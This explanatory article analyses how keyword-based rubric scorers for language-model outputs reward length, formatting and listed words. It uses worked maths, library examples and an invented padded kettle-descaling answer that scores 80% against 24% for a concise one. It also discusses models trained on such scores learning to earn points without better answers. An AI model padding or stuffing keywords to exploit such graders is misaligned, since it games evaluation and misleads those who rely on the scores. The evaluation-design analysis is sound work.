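# Length and Structure Bias in Keyword-Based Rubric Scoring of Language-Model Outputs

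## What a keyword-based rubric scorer is and what counts as bias

A keyword-based rubric scorer is a program that grades a language model's answer by searching it for listed words, text patterns or formatting marks and adding up points for the matches. Neither a person nor a model reads the answer. The simplest version might give one point for each "therefore" and one for each bullet, because its author takes connecting words as a sign of reasoning and bullets as a sign of organisation. Longer and more heavily formatted answers tend to contain more of the listed items, so they can score higher without being more useful to the person who asked.

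A *rubric* is a list of criteria for grading a piece of work. Many rubrics group their criteria under *dimensions*, which are named qualities such as depth or actionability (how easily a reader could act on the advice). A *weight* fixes how much each criterion or dimension counts, and the *total score* is the weighted sum, usually divided by the highest sum an answer could reach. Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026), in *ExecRubrics*, a paper on turning written rubrics into scoring programs, give the formula as

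$$E_R(y \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \, f_i(x,y)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \, m_i \, \mathbb{1}[p_i > 0]}$$

where *x* is the question, *y* the answer, *p<sub>i</sub>* the points for criterion *i*, *f<sub>i</sub>* the result of the check for that criterion and *m<sub>i</sub>* the highest result the check can return. Criteria with negative points are penalties, and they stay out of the denominator.

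A developer's post by Katta, in *prompt-eval-rubric*, describes a small Python library that works this way. Its sample rubric has four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| At most 500 characters | 0.3 |
| Contains "summary" and "key points" | 0.4 |
| Does not contain "I apologize" or "As an AI" | 0.2 |
| Contains no date in year-month-day form | 0.1 |

An answer of 450 characters that includes "summary", omits "key points" and breaks no other rule scores 0.3 + (0.4 × 0.5) + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8, which is above the library's default pass mark of 0.7. An answer consisting only of the words "summary key points" would score a perfect 1.0.

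The keyword check in this library measures *coverage*, the share of the listed words that occur at least once. A scorer can also count every hit, or divide the hits by the number of words in the answer to get a *density*. The requirement to include "summary" is a *presence-based criterion*, which an answer meets by containing something specified. Adding text never lowers the score on such a criterion. If the list is of forbidden phrases, added text can lower the score but never raise it.

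### Three kinds of grader

The main alternative to a keyword program is an *LLM judge*, a large language model that grades an answer or chooses between two. The judge often works from a *natural-language rubric*, a list of criteria written in ordinary sentences that a person or model has to interpret. The documentation for one testing tool, promptfoo's *LLM Rubric*, includes the criterion "Is not apologetic and provides a clear, concise answer". A word list could catch an apology, but deciding whether an answer is clear requires interpretation. In the version that Dhole and colleagues formalise, the judge returns 1 or 0 for each criterion and the score is a weighted sum, much as it is for a keyword program.

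An LLM judge can also work without a rubric. Dhole and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a single file of questions and asked it to pick the preferred response in each row, without giving it any criteria.

These kinds mix in practice. In *ExecRubrics* a language model writes the scoring program once, from criteria in plain English, and the program then runs on any number of answers with no model involved. Some of those programs call text-processing libraries, while the ones GPT-5.5 wrote rely heavily on word lists. mycontext's *OutputEvaluator*, a tool that scores answers on five weighted dimensions, has a "hybrid" mode in which fixed rules settle the obvious cases and an LLM judge takes the borderline ones. (Confusingly, Strands Agents also has a tool with the name OutputEvaluator, and that one uses an LLM judge.)

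Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sorts graders into code-based, model-based and human. It treats expert human judgement as the standard for calibrating model-based graders.

### Why developers use keyword programs

Katta puts cost first among the reasons for using rules. A pipeline that runs 10,000 times a day, with a small judge model at $0.001 per call, spends $10 a day on grading, while a rule costs almost nothing. That $10 is small, but it grows with the traffic and the price of the judge. Rules can also save time. The fastest set of programs in *ExecRubrics* took 0.0088 seconds per query on average, about 192 times as fast as an LLM judge with a written rubric, which took 1.688 seconds.

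Keyword programs also give the same answer the same score every time. LLM judges may not, and their verdicts depend on how they are asked. Dhole and colleagues had one judge model (Qwen3-14B) grade arguments. It picked the better argument in 65% of pairs when it answered yes or no to each criterion, and in 90% when it scored each criterion from 1 to 10.

Anyone can also open the program and see where each point came from, including the mistakes. Dhole and colleagues report that one generated function declared a maximum of 20 points although its positive parts added up to 19. Nobody could find that kind of error by looking at a judge's verdicts. But a model, or the person training it, can exploit the same openness to collect points without giving a better answer.

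Several developers have published tools of this type. Comet's *Heuristic metrics* documents checks for a given string, a text pattern or forbidden phrases, and a function that averages several metrics into one number. tadstech's *Evaluate LLM Outputs* is a rule-based grader that gives marks from 1 to 5. These pages show that the tools exist, but not how widely they are used. Katta's library was still awaiting release on Python's package index at the time of the post.

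The developers acknowledge the limits. tadstech warns of false positives from keyword detection and says the tool has no semantic understanding. Katta recommends a judge model for questions like "Is this factually correct?" and rule-based checks for word limits and required phrases. Anthropic describes code-based graders as brittle because a valid answer may not match the expected pattern. Keyword programs agree with human preferences much more on some datasets than on others.

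### Length bias and the three routes from length to score

*Length bias* is a change in score that length itself causes, with the useful content held fixed. It can favor longer or shorter outputs. *BiasScope* (2026), a paper on automatically detecting the biases of LLM judges, includes a similar sample definition in one of its prompts, describing a tendency to prefer longer or shorter text without regard to its quality or relevance.

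The definition depends mostly on the phrase "held fixed". *One Bias After Another* (2026), a study of reward models (models that score answers, typically to train other models), tests for length bias with grade-school maths problems, where a correct solution can be two lines or two pages long. The study's stated target is that verbosity alone should never make a wrong answer outscore a right one. This does not require scores to be unrelated to length across all answers, which would be a bad requirement because some long answers deserve their higher scores.

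Length can reach the score by three routes.

A longer answer may score higher because it contains more useful content, such as a second remedy or a warning that the short answer left out. The extra points are then correct. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) studied votes on Compar:IA, a French government site where people compare two anonymous answers. The odds of winning were 8.3% higher for the longer answer for each standard deviation of difference in length. The paper declines to call this a bias, because the longer answer may have been more complete, and notes that removing the effect of length can remove real information about quality.

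Each additional sentence is another chance for an accidental hit, where a listed word appears for reasons unrelated to quality. The argument-grading program that GPT-5.5 wrote for *ExecRubrics* has a list of conclusion markers that includes "so". The program searches for those two letters anywhere in the text, so it also matches "also", "person" and "reason". Its cogency check adds two points out of ten if it detects a conclusion and subtracts two if it doesn't, so a stray "also" can raise the score by up to four points.

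**Some scorers reward length or layout directly.** The same check adds a point if the argument has at least 40 words. Other scorers give credit for headings or numbered steps, as mycontext does in what it calls "reasoning depth".

Score gains from accidental hits or direct rewards count as bias, but gains from extra useful content do not. *Penalizing Length* (2025), which studies metrics that estimate translation quality, similarly distinguishes adding more correct content from changing verbosity while content and quality stay fixed.

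The 40-word rule fails as a measure of substance when an answer contains *padding*, which is text that gives the reader nothing new. Adding five empty words to a 35-word argument earns the point without developing the argument any further. On ordinary answers, the rule may be a reasonable stand-in for substance, since a one-line argument rarely develops a case.

*Structure bias* is a change in score caused by headings, lists, bold type or similar formatting while the content stays the same. It is hard to separate from length bias in ordinary data because longer answers usually have more lists and bold type.

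### Construct-irrelevant features

Educational testing had terms for this problem long before language models existed. *Validity*, the opening chapter of the American Educational Research Association's *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, uses *construct* for the concept or characteristic that a test is meant to measure. A *construct-irrelevant feature* is a property that affects the score but isn't part of the construct. The chapter gives the example of handwriting, which should not affect how a judge grades the content of an essay.

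Whether a feature is irrelevant depends on the purpose of the test. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, worked with a test of personal and professional skills in which students say how they would handle a difficult situation. Spelling and grammar are irrelevant there, but they would be part of what a language exam measures. Whether length matters also depends on the purpose. Katta wrote a length check because a client's spec capped summaries at 500 words, so a 2,000-word summary was a worse answer for that client. One of the medical programs in *ExecRubrics* requires at least 80 words for full marks on "substance", but only 10 if the question contains a word like "brief" or "concise". If a user asks for a bulleted list, bullets are part of a good answer.

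Nobody can call a scorer biased until its developer has said what the score is for. Developers often do this implicitly through the names they give the dimensions. People are likely to read a score labelled "reasoning depth" as a measure of reasoning, and that reading is justified only if counting "because" and "however" measures reasoning.

*Validity* also names the opposite fault, *construct underrepresentation*, where a test leaves out important parts of what it should measure. A keyword scorer can easily have both faults. It may give points for an empty "therefore" and none for a sound inference made without the word.

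### What different kinds of evidence can show

The easiest way to look for length bias is to read the scoring rule. If an answer earns a point for meeting a 40-word threshold, the rule rewards length, and no experiment is needed to establish that. But you can't learn from the rule how often real answers fall near the threshold, or whether the extra words in those answers are filler.

A *perturbation test* deliberately changes one property of an answer and checks whether the score moves as it should. Walsh and Ivan re-scored altered copies of 545 student responses, some with the whole response pasted in a second time and others with an added sentence that restated the scenario. If only one property has changed, the cause of a change in score is clear. The test's weak point is that it assumes the edit leaves the useful content unchanged. For example, Walsh and Ivan also added a stock sentence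 promising a respectful and non-confrontational approach, which they concede adds some meaning.

Agreement studies compare a scorer's verdicts with people's. A common measure is *preference accuracy*, the share of answer pairs in which the scorer gives the higher score to the answer that people preferred. High agreement alone does not show that a scorer is valid. In *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, Perelman quotes Attali and Burstein, who work on automated essay scoring, acknowledging that a program that considers only essay length can agree with human graders almost as well as the graders agree with each other. "Clearly, such a system is not valid", they add. A careful study therefore includes a *length-only baseline*, a scorer whose only input is answer length. If a keyword scorer cannot beat this baseline, the comparison provides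 no evidence that its word lists add anything.

The link between length and human grades also varies with writing time. In the data Perelman assembled, length accounted for 40–60% of the variation in scores when students had 25 minutes to write, about 20% when they had an hour, and 10% or less when they had three days. The exact percentages deserve some caution because Perelman openly opposes automated essay scoring and pooled figures from several sources. Still, a scorer that matches human graders on essays written in a hurry could do much worse on essays written with more time.

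Researchers can test a scorer by using its score as a reward in training, so that a model learns to produce whatever raises it, and then comparing the score with a separate measure of quality. If the score rises while quality stays flat, the model has learned to earn points without giving better answers. A fixed collection of answers may never expose this weakness, because no model produced them to get a high score. Dhole and colleagues acknowledge this risk for their own programs and leave the test to future work. A training run is expensive, and its result holds for one model, one rubric and one training method. It also may not identify the faulty rule, which researchers would then have to find by rereading the code or making controlled edits.

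## How counting turns length and formatting into points

Anyone who can read a keyword scorer's rules can predict much of its behaviour on long answers before running it. This requires knowing how often the listed words appear in ordinary text and how the program converts matches into points.

### Why longer answers collect more hits

Suppose a listed word appears on average once every 500 words, a rate of *r* = 1/500. An answer of *L* words then contains *r* × *L* hits on average, which is 0.3 hits at 150 words and 1.2 at 600.

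The chance of finding the word at least once takes one more step. If each position in the answer holds the listed word with probability *r*, the chance that every position misses is (1 − *r*)<sup>*L*</sup>, which is very close to e<sup>−*rL*</sup> when *r* is small. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

$$1 - e^{-rL}$$

If all the words on a list have the same rate, this is also the expected coverage. With *r* = 1/500, a 150-word answer covers 26% of the list on average and a 600-word answer covers 70%, even though both use the listed words at the same rate.

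The formula assumes independence, meaning that one occurrence of a word makes another neither more nor less likely. In real writing, an answer that mentions "mitigation" once will probably mention it again, while many other answers never mention it. This clustering means that fewer answers contain the word at all, so coverage is lower than the formula predicts. The rate can also change with length, for instance if the extra words in a long answer form a table of figures with no connectives. The percentages are therefore rough, but the direction of the length effect is more reliable, because appending text to an answer never removes an existing hit.

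The same reasoning applies to rubric criteria, since a longer response has more opportunities to satisfy them. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) starts from this premise. In the study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max responded to 406 clinical scenarios under prompts that asked for concise, default or detailed responses. From the concise to the detailed prompt, the median length rose from about 506 to 1,905 characters for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from about 824 to 2,519 for Qwen3.8-Max. Both models' scores rose with length. The paper attributes the rise to length and content together, since a model told to give detail may well add clinical substance. The result is therefore consistent with longer responses having more opportunities to score, but it doesn't isolate that effect.

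### What the program does with the hits

Take a list of ten words, each with a rate of 1/500, so that the whole list produces two hits per 100 words. Five common scoring rules treat those hits very differently:

| Scoring rule | 150-word answer | 600-word answer |
|---|---|---|
| Raw count | 3 hits | 12 hits |
| Coverage | 26% | 70% |
| Count capped at 5 | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| Chance of reaching a threshold of 5 hits | 18% | 99% |
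| Density | 2 per 100 words | 2 per 100 words |

The figures for the cap and the threshold come from the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for the number of independent rare events in a stretch of time or text. If λ is the expected number of hits (here 3 and 12), the chance of at least *t* hits is

$$P(N \ge t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda}\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\frac{\lambda^i}{i!}$$

The average capped count is the sum of these chances for *t* = 1 up to the cap.

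A raw count grows in proportion to length and has no upper limit, so it is unreliable for comparing texts of different lengths. *Who Flips?* (2026) tested whether models abandon correct answers when they receive an argument for a wrong one, and counted phrases of resistance, such as "I maintain", and of capitulation, such as "you are right", in the replies. Replies in which the model kept its answer contained more phrases of resistance, but they were also longer (about 1,800 characters against 1,150), so length could account for part of that difference. Length can't explain why the replies in which the model gave way contained about six times as many phrases of capitulation, because those replies were shorter.

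Coverage also rises with length, but it flattens out. In the ten-word example the first 150 words cover 26% of the list, while the 150 words after the 600th add only about 8 percentage points. How far the rise amounts to bias depends on the list. *A Judge-free LLM Open-ended Generation Benchmark Based on the Distributional Hypothesis* (2025) scores "helpfulness" as the share of required terms that a response contains, and the terms belong to the question. For "What is superconductivity?" they include "temperature", "resistance", "magnetic" and either "zero" or "0". It is hard to explain superconductivity without these words, so a hit is much less likely to be an accident than a stray "however" would be. (The benchmark also discounts text beyond 100 characters, which limits what a long response can gain.)

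A capped count rises like a raw count until it reaches the cap, then stays constant. In the example, nearly every answer already has full marks at 600 words, so a 1,200-word answer has little or no advantage over a 600-word one, but a 150-word answer still tends to score lower than both.

When a scorer awards points at thresholds, extra text raises the score only if it brings the count to the next threshold. Bellamer's *Building CDDBS* gives the code for a scorer that grades a language model's briefings on suspected disinformation. One function counts tags that mark the type of evidence, such as [POST] or [NETWORK]. Eight or more tags earn 4 points, four to seven earn 2, and fewer earn nothing. The fifth, sixth and seventh tags therefore add nothing, and the eighth adds 2 points. If tags occur on average once per 100 words, a 200-word briefing earns an average of 0.3 points for them and an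 800-word briefing earns 3.0.

The same function checks what share of the findings carry a tag and gives 3 points if the share is at least 80%. This check doesn't inherently favor longer outputs, because the share stays the same when findings and tags increase in proportion. The post also describes a second program, which looks for known disinformation themes. It counts how many of a theme's keywords appear in the text and reports high confidence at five or more, so a long article about NATO can reach that level more easily than a short one. Bellamer describes this as converting "keyword density" into a confidence level, but the code never divides the count by length.

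Penalties reverse the length bias. A rule that deducts points at the third forbidden phrase penalises long answers more often, for the same reason that a rule awarding points at the third approved phrase favours them.

Density is the only rule in the table whose average doesn't change with length. However, a useful sentence with no listed word lowers the density, and a three-word answer made entirely of keywords has a density of 100%. Density is also erratic in short texts, where a single word can change it a lot. With the ten-word list, a program that flags any answer above 4 hits per 100 words, twice the average, will flag 8% of 50-word answers and about 0.2% of 500-word answers, although the underlying rate is the same in both. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) dropped texts under 20 words for this reason when they measured how confidently models worded their moral verdicts in *The Fragility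 Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*.

Some ratios tend to favour shorter texts. The JavaScript package described in Pkg Stats' *output-grade* includes lexical diversity, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, in its coherence score. Long texts reuse "the", "is" and the name of their subject, so this ratio falls as a text grows even if the writing stays equally varied. The package also measures the fraction of three-word sequences that occur more than once, and a longer text has more chances to repeat one. A scorer with several dimensions can therefore favour long answers on some and short answers on others, and which of them the total score favours depends on the weights.

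### Depth and actionability

For example, the "reasoning depth" dimension of mycontext's OutputEvaluator tool adds 0.07 units for each discourse marker, such as "because", "however" or "furthermore", and 0.4 units for each quantified claim, meaning a figure like "23%" or "2 weeks". Six discourse markers therefore add 0.42 units, slightly more than one figure does.

There is a decent argument for giving figures the larger weight. mycontext cites research on argument quality and points out that a reader can verify "declined 23%" but not "declined significantly". Its model sentence, "Performance declined 23% YoY from Q2 2023 to Q2 2024", contains three figures worth 1.2 units, and a writer would need 18 connectives to beat it. But the program can't detect whether performance fell by 23%, so an invented figure scores as much as a real one, as does an accurate but irrelevant figure.

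The documented weights do not adjust for length. At two connectives per 100 words, a 150-word answer gets 0.21 units from connectives and a 600-word answer gets 0.84, a difference worth more than one and a half figures. If the longer answer also contains more figures, the gap widens. Since the dimension score runs from 0 to 1, there must be a point beyond which more connectives add nothing.

The "actionability" dimension counts phrases such as "should", "recommend", "implement" and "next step". "You should restart the server" gets a hit, while "Restart the server" contains none of them, although it is just as easy to act on. The dimension also counts percentages, dollar figures, time frames and list items that contain action language.

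Several of these features count more than once. A figure like "15%" raises both depth and actionability. A numbered list of recommendations can raise depth (which counts numbered steps), actionability (which counts action items) and, if the user asked for a list, "structure compliance". Those three dimensions carry 55% of the total weight, so one layout choice can affect more than half of the score, even though the five dimensions are named as if they were measured separately.

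The remaining dimensions use the same kind of evidence. For "instruction following", the program takes verbs from the request and searches for them in the answer. A request to "identify root causes and recommend solutions" yields "identify" and "recommend". An answer that identifies the cause without using the word "identify" misses that match, while a padded opening that restates the request matches both verbs. "Cognitive scaffolding" checks whether the answer uses an analytical framework, such as a risk analysis or a list of pros and cons. Its keywords include "risk", "impact", "test" and "gap", which are common enough to appear in a long answer to almost any business question.

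One rule in "instruction following" works against long answers, because more sentences mean more chances to trigger it. If the text matches a known refusal phrase, the program caps the dimension at 0.05 whatever else the answer contains. The cap stops refusals from scoring the same as answers, which they could do before. But the list of phrases includes "I don't have access to real-time data", which a model can write as an honest caveat in the middle of a full answer. The dimension has a weight of 25%, so that caveat can lower the total score by up to 24 points out of 100.

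### Structure

The "structural completeness" function in the CDDBS scorer gives one point for each of seven section names it finds in the briefing, including "key findings", "limitations" and "methodology". It then adds a bonus if the text contains "##", for a heading, or "\*\*", for bold type. The code describes the bonus as "up to 3" points, but it is always 3 when awarded, because the section names can earn at most 7 of the 10 available points.

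Putting one word in bold is therefore worth as much as including three required sections. A complete briefing in plain text can score at most 7 out of 10. The program searches for the section names anywhere in the text, without checking for a section underneath, so a single bold line listing the seven names, twelve words in total, scores 10 out of 10.

The rule gives the same 3 points to any answer that contains markup, whether it has one pair of asterisks or forty headings. Long answers are more likely to earn these points because they are more likely to contain at least one mark.

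Bellamer openly says that the scorer evaluates structure and not truth. It argues that the required structure forces the model to do the work behind it, because a model can't write a POST tag with a link unless it has a specific post to refer to. That argument has some force for evidence tags if someone follows the links, but the scorer doesn't, and language models do invent references. The argument has no force for bold type, because a model can make a word bold without doing any analysis.

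The "structure compliance" dimension in mycontext compares the answer with the requested format, so headings count as following the instructions. The CDDBS bonus is part of a fixed rubric and applies to every briefing.

### Hedging

A hedge is a word or phrase that softens a claim, such as "perhaps", "likely" or "in most cases". Developers and researchers count hedges for opposite purposes.

Some scorers treat hedging phrases as a fault. The actionability dimension in mycontext takes off 5% for at least one phrase such as "it depends" or "generally speaking", and 15% for three or more. The reasoning is that an answer that qualifies every recommendation gives the user nothing to act on. The package that Pkg Stats lists counts "I think", "probably" and "might" towards "hallucination risk", but also counts "definitely", "certainly" and "always" as signs of inflated confidence. It takes the worst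 result among its checks, so an answer can lose marks for either kind of wording.

Others reward hedging. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) contains a rubric for an LLM judge that measures how open a reply is to the other person's view. It awards 0 to 4 positive points for hedging, and its examples include "it depends", "I think" and "might". Filler that puts no real limit on certainty is supposed to earn nothing. A model can try to apply that exception, but a scorer that only matches words against a list can't.

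The "confidence signaling" function in the CDDBS scorer also rewards expressed uncertainty. It gives 3 points if "high confidence", "moderate confidence" or "low confidence" appears anywhere in the briefing, up to 3 more for such phrases in the key findings, 2 if "confidence" and "factor" both appear, and 2 if the text avoids words like "obviously" and "definitely". Bellamer writes that a briefing with the phrase "we assess with moderate confidence" gets full marks. In the published code, that phrase alone gets 5 points out of 10, or 6 if it appears in the key findings. Full marks require stating a confidence level at least three times in that section, which a briefing with one short finding has little reason to do.

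A third use treats hedges as a sign of the model's own uncertainty. In *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) counted hedge words in answers from Llama 2 models and tested whether the count could identify unanswerable questions (such as which colour of iPhone Einstein preferred) and wrong answers. They measured this with AUROC, which here is the chance that an answer from the problem group contains more hedges than one from the other group, so random guessing would score 0.5. For unanswerable questions, the count reached 0.75 in the chat-trained models, and a cut-off on it caught nearly half of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the answerable ones. For wrong answers, the average was 0.53, barely better than chance.

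So the hedge count gave information about one kind of uncertainty and almost none about another. These results don't support marking answers down for hedging on the theory that hedged answers are wrong more often. Tomani and colleagues also used a raw count, so part of the 0.75 could come from length if the models wrote longer replies to unanswerable questions.

The disagreement extends to single words:

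| Word or phrase | Treatment |
|---|---|
| "however" | Adds to reasoning depth in mycontext; counts as a hedge in *Who Flips?*; left out by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, who class it as text structure |
| "therefore" | Adds to reasoning depth in mycontext; counts as a sign of confidence in *Who Flips?* |
| "it depends" | Lowers actionability in mycontext; raises the mark in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* |
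| "definitely" | Costs points with Bellamer; raises "hallucination risk" in the package that Pkg Stats lists |

These sources measure different things, so they could all be right. But a total that includes a hedge count means little until the developer has said whether hedging is good or bad for the task. Counting "it depends" as a hedge treats a doctor's "it depends on your kidney function" the same as a consultant's "it depends on many factors", although only the doctor names a specific factor.

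Penalties triggered by a fixed number of hedges also lower the scores of longer answers. Suppose every answer hedges once per 200 words on average. Under a Poisson model, the chance of three or more hedges is 8% in a 200-word answer and 76% in an 800-word answer. On the mycontext scale, the average deduction rises from about 4% to about 12.5%, although both answers hedge at the same rate. The rise is slower if the program counts each distinct phrase only once. A long answer can therefore gain points for connectives and lose points for hedges, and the total score may hide both effects.

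How soon an answer reaches three hedges also depends on the list. van Nuenen and Sachdeva use 12 entries. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a human–computer interaction conference, uses 57, including "around", "rather" and "quite". *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) uses 134 single words and 45 longer phrases. The largest of these lists, with 536 terms, is in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), which compares AI-drafted medical notes with the versions that clinicians signed off. A limit of three hedges would be lenient with the 12-entry list but very strict with the 536-term one.

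A longer list does not necessarily measure hedging better. Three reviewers judged that 386 of those 536 terms make a statement less certain. Another 46, such as "definitely" and "always", make it more certain, and 104, such as "conclusion", do neither. A program that treated every term as a sign of doubt would be wrong about 28% of the list.

### How a program decides that a word is present

These calculations take the hit rate as given. In practice, it depends on how the program matches words, and the simplest method finds far too many matches.

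Substring matching finds "so" inside "also". The "Contains" check in Pydantic's evaluation library uses it for strings, which works well when testing for one exact expected phrase but badly for word lists. *Who Flips?* also uses substring matching. Words on its hedge list appear inside unrelated words, such as "but" in "distribution" and "attribute", "may" in "mayor", and "though" in "thought". Its list of confident words has the same problem, with "thus" appearing in "enthusiasm". The paper presents its lists as lightweight proxies and draws only descriptive conclusions from them, and the lists could support little more than that.

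In a scorer, the same shortcut adds or removes points. The CDDBS code forbids "definitely", so a briefing that reports an account as "suspended indefinitely" loses 2 points for false certainty. A briefing with "confidence" in one paragraph and "satisfactory" in another gets 2 points for documenting its confidence factors, because "satisfactory" contains "factor". False matches like these raise *r*, and any increase in *r* adds more hits to a long answer than to a short one.

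A *word boundary* rule fixes most of this by requiring a space, a punctuation mark, or the start or end of the text on each side of the match. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva use such boundaries and allow different endings only where they want them, so that "seem" also finds "seems" and "seemingly". With boundaries, however, "likely" no longer finds "unlikely", which also expresses uncertainty. Boundaries also can't separate two meanings of one spelling, so a search that ignores capital letters counts the month of May as a hedge.

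Negation is harder to handle. "This briefing has no limitations section" earns the CDDBS point for a limitations section. To exclude phrases like "not clearly", van Nuenen and Sachdeva ignore a match if "not", "no", "never" or a similar word appears in the three words before it. This handles the common pattern but fails on others. In "I would not call this argument clearly wrong", "not" is four words before "clearly", so the program counts the sentence as confident. In "There is no doubt this clearly breaks the rule", "no" is within three words of "clearly", so the program ignores a confident statement.

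Lists also miss synonyms. A writer can give a reason with "since", "which is why" or a colon, and a list that contains only "because" will match none of them. The benchmark with the superconductivity question handles a simple case by accepting either "zero" or "0". Bellamer acknowledges that paraphrases of known disinformation themes won't match. Missed synonyms can hurt short answers more, because a longer answer that repeats its point has more chances to use the listed wording.

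Adding synonyms to a keyword list helps only until the new entries match text unrelated to the quality being scored. In *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025), for example, the Gemini model extracted phrases that express uncertainty about a particular medical finding. The most common was "or", with 373 cases, ahead of "likely" with 239 and "may" with 215. "Or" does express doubt in a sentence that offers two possible diagnoses, but a keyword program with "or" on its list would also count "twice or three times a day". Another frequent phrase was "cannot be excluded", which a list of single words can't represent and a crude negation rule might discard.

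Reading real examples helps to find such errors. Before they settled their list, van Nuenen and Sachdeva looked at 200 random uses of "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid", which some would class as hedges. None was a true hedge, and two thirds were plain assertions, like "Your reaction is reasonable", so they left the words out. They warn that they based this decision on moral advice and that it may not carry over to other subjects. Developers do reuse word lists, however, and so adopt choices that were made for a different kind of text.

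Even a perfect match shows only that a word is present. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* states that its method checks only whether a word is on the list, so a hedge that a paper quotes from someone else counts as much as one of its own. This is acceptable in a study of how academic style has changed, but it is a more serious weakness in a program that decides whether an answer passes.

### A worked example

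The following scorer is an invention for this example, but each rule has a counterpart among those above. It has five dimensions worth 5 points each and matches whole words, ignoring capitals. The question is how to descale a kettle. The short answer has 41 words:

> Half-fill the kettle with equal parts white vinegar and water. Boil it, then leave it for 30 minutes, because the acid needs time to dissolve the scale. Pour it away, then boil and discard fresh water twice to clear the taste.

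The long answer has 95 words, not counting the list numbers, and gives the same instructions:

> **How to descale a kettle**
>
> Limescale is a common problem. However, there is a well-known solution, and it is worth following each step with care.
>
> 1. First of all, you should half-fill the kettle with equal parts white vinegar and water.
> 2. Furthermore, you should boil it, then leave it for 30 minutes, because the acid needs time to dissolve the scale.
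> 3. As a next step, you should pour it away.
> 4. Therefore, all that remains is to boil and discard fresh water twice to clear the taste.
>
> Generally speaking, a clean kettle is a pleasure to use.

| Dimension | Rule | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 1 point for each "because", "therefore", "however" or "furthermore", up to 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Breadth | 1 point for each of "cause", "problem", "solution", "risk" and "benefit" that occurs at least once | 0 | 2 |
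| Actionability | "should", "recommend" or "next step": 2 points for one or two hits, 5 points for three or more | 0 | 5 |
| Structure | 3 points for any bold type or heading, 2 points for a numbered or bulleted list | 0 | 5 |
| Commitment | 5 points, less 1 for one or two of "it depends", "generally speaking", "in most cases" and "could potentially", or less 3 for three or more | 5 | 4 |
| Total | Out of 25 | 6 | 20 |

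The short answer scores 24% and the long one 80%. With a pass mark of 70%, the default in some of these libraries, the scorer would reject the short answer and accept the long one.

The long answer is a deliberate worst case, with padding chosen to match the lists. It shows that these rules can reverse a sensible judgement, but not how often they do so on ordinary model answers.

In the example, formatting accounts for 5 of the 14 points between the two answers, and the added words account for the other 9. Numbering the short answer's sentences and putting one phrase in bold would raise its score from 6 to 11 without adding a word, and removing the layout from the long answer would lower its score from 20 to 15. Some people would defend part of the formatting credit because numbered steps are easier to follow while holding a kettle, but the 3 points for the bold title are harder to defend.

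The nine points from wording come from particular words, not from length itself. Adding 54 words that were on none of the lists would have left the short answer at 6. The scores differ most on actionability, where the short answer gets zero even though every sentence in it is an instruction, because the sentences are in the imperative and don't use listed words such as "should".

Substring matching gives both answers another point for breadth, since it finds "cause" inside "because". The long answer still scores higher on depth when connectives are counted by density, with 4.2 per 100 words against 2.4 for the short one. Dividing by length corrects for padding that contains few listed words, but the padding here contains many.

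## Controlled experiments: padding, repeating and stuffing text

The kettle example uses invented answers. No published study appears to have run a perturbation test on real language-model answers with a keyword scorer for breadth, depth, actionability and hedging. The closest tests are of automated essay scoring, where researchers have padded, copied and garbled texts since at least 2001.

Two studies of model answers come close to a controlled experiment on length. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* changed content and length together. *DistressBench* (2026), a benchmark of how models support people in crisis, compared replies of different lengths without editing any of them. Across all replies to the same task, length and score had a linear correlation of 0.43, perhaps partly because better models write more. Across three attempts by the same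 model at the same task, the correlation was 0.26, so a model tended to score higher when it happened to write more.

For the "harmless response" dimension, the correlation across all replies was −0.04, as one would expect of criteria that reward restraint. But crisis lines and safety plans also add length, so even the 0.26 correlation reflects both padding and content that clinicians wanted.

### How length gets into an essay score

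Most of the published tests concern e-rater, a program that Educational Testing Service (ETS) built to grade essays for exams such as the GRE. It measures features such as grammatical errors, rare words and transition terms, and combines them in a weighted sum, much as a keyword scorer does. ETS sets the weights by linear regression, to best reproduce the grades human readers gave to a large set of essays, whereas the developer of a keyword rubric usually chooses the points by judgement.

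*The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) traces this approach to Ellis Page, who in the 1960s distinguished the quality a grader cares about, such as good diction, from a measurable stand-in for it, such as the share of uncommon words. Perelman objects that a writer can supply the stand-in without the quality, just as an interior decorator can buy books by the foot to fill a wall that would normally suggest a well-read owner.

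Length can affect such a score even if no feature is called "length". According to Perelman, e-rater measures organisation by the number of discourse elements (roughly, paragraphs) and development by their average length. If an essay of *L* words has *k* elements, these values are *k* and *L*/*k*, and their product is *L*. Adding words therefore raises at least one of them.

Chodorow and Burstein (2004), in *Beyond Essay Length*, examined how length affected automated scores of essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. An early version of the scoring program, e-rater99, explained little of the variation in human grades beyond what essay length alone predicted. A later version, e-rater01, did significantly better and depended less on length, because it relied more on topical content and on the complexity and diversity of the vocabulary. Human grades were also related to length,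 so a program fitted to them can learn to reward length without anyone intending it.

### Essays written to fool the scorer

Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001), in *Stumping E-Rater*, invited people to trick the e-rater scoring program. The 27 participants included students, linguistics professors and ETS assessment specialists. They received a description of how e-rater worked, including the cue words it looked for, and wrote essays that they expected it to score too high or too low. Two trained readers graded the same essays without knowing which were meant to score too high and which too low.

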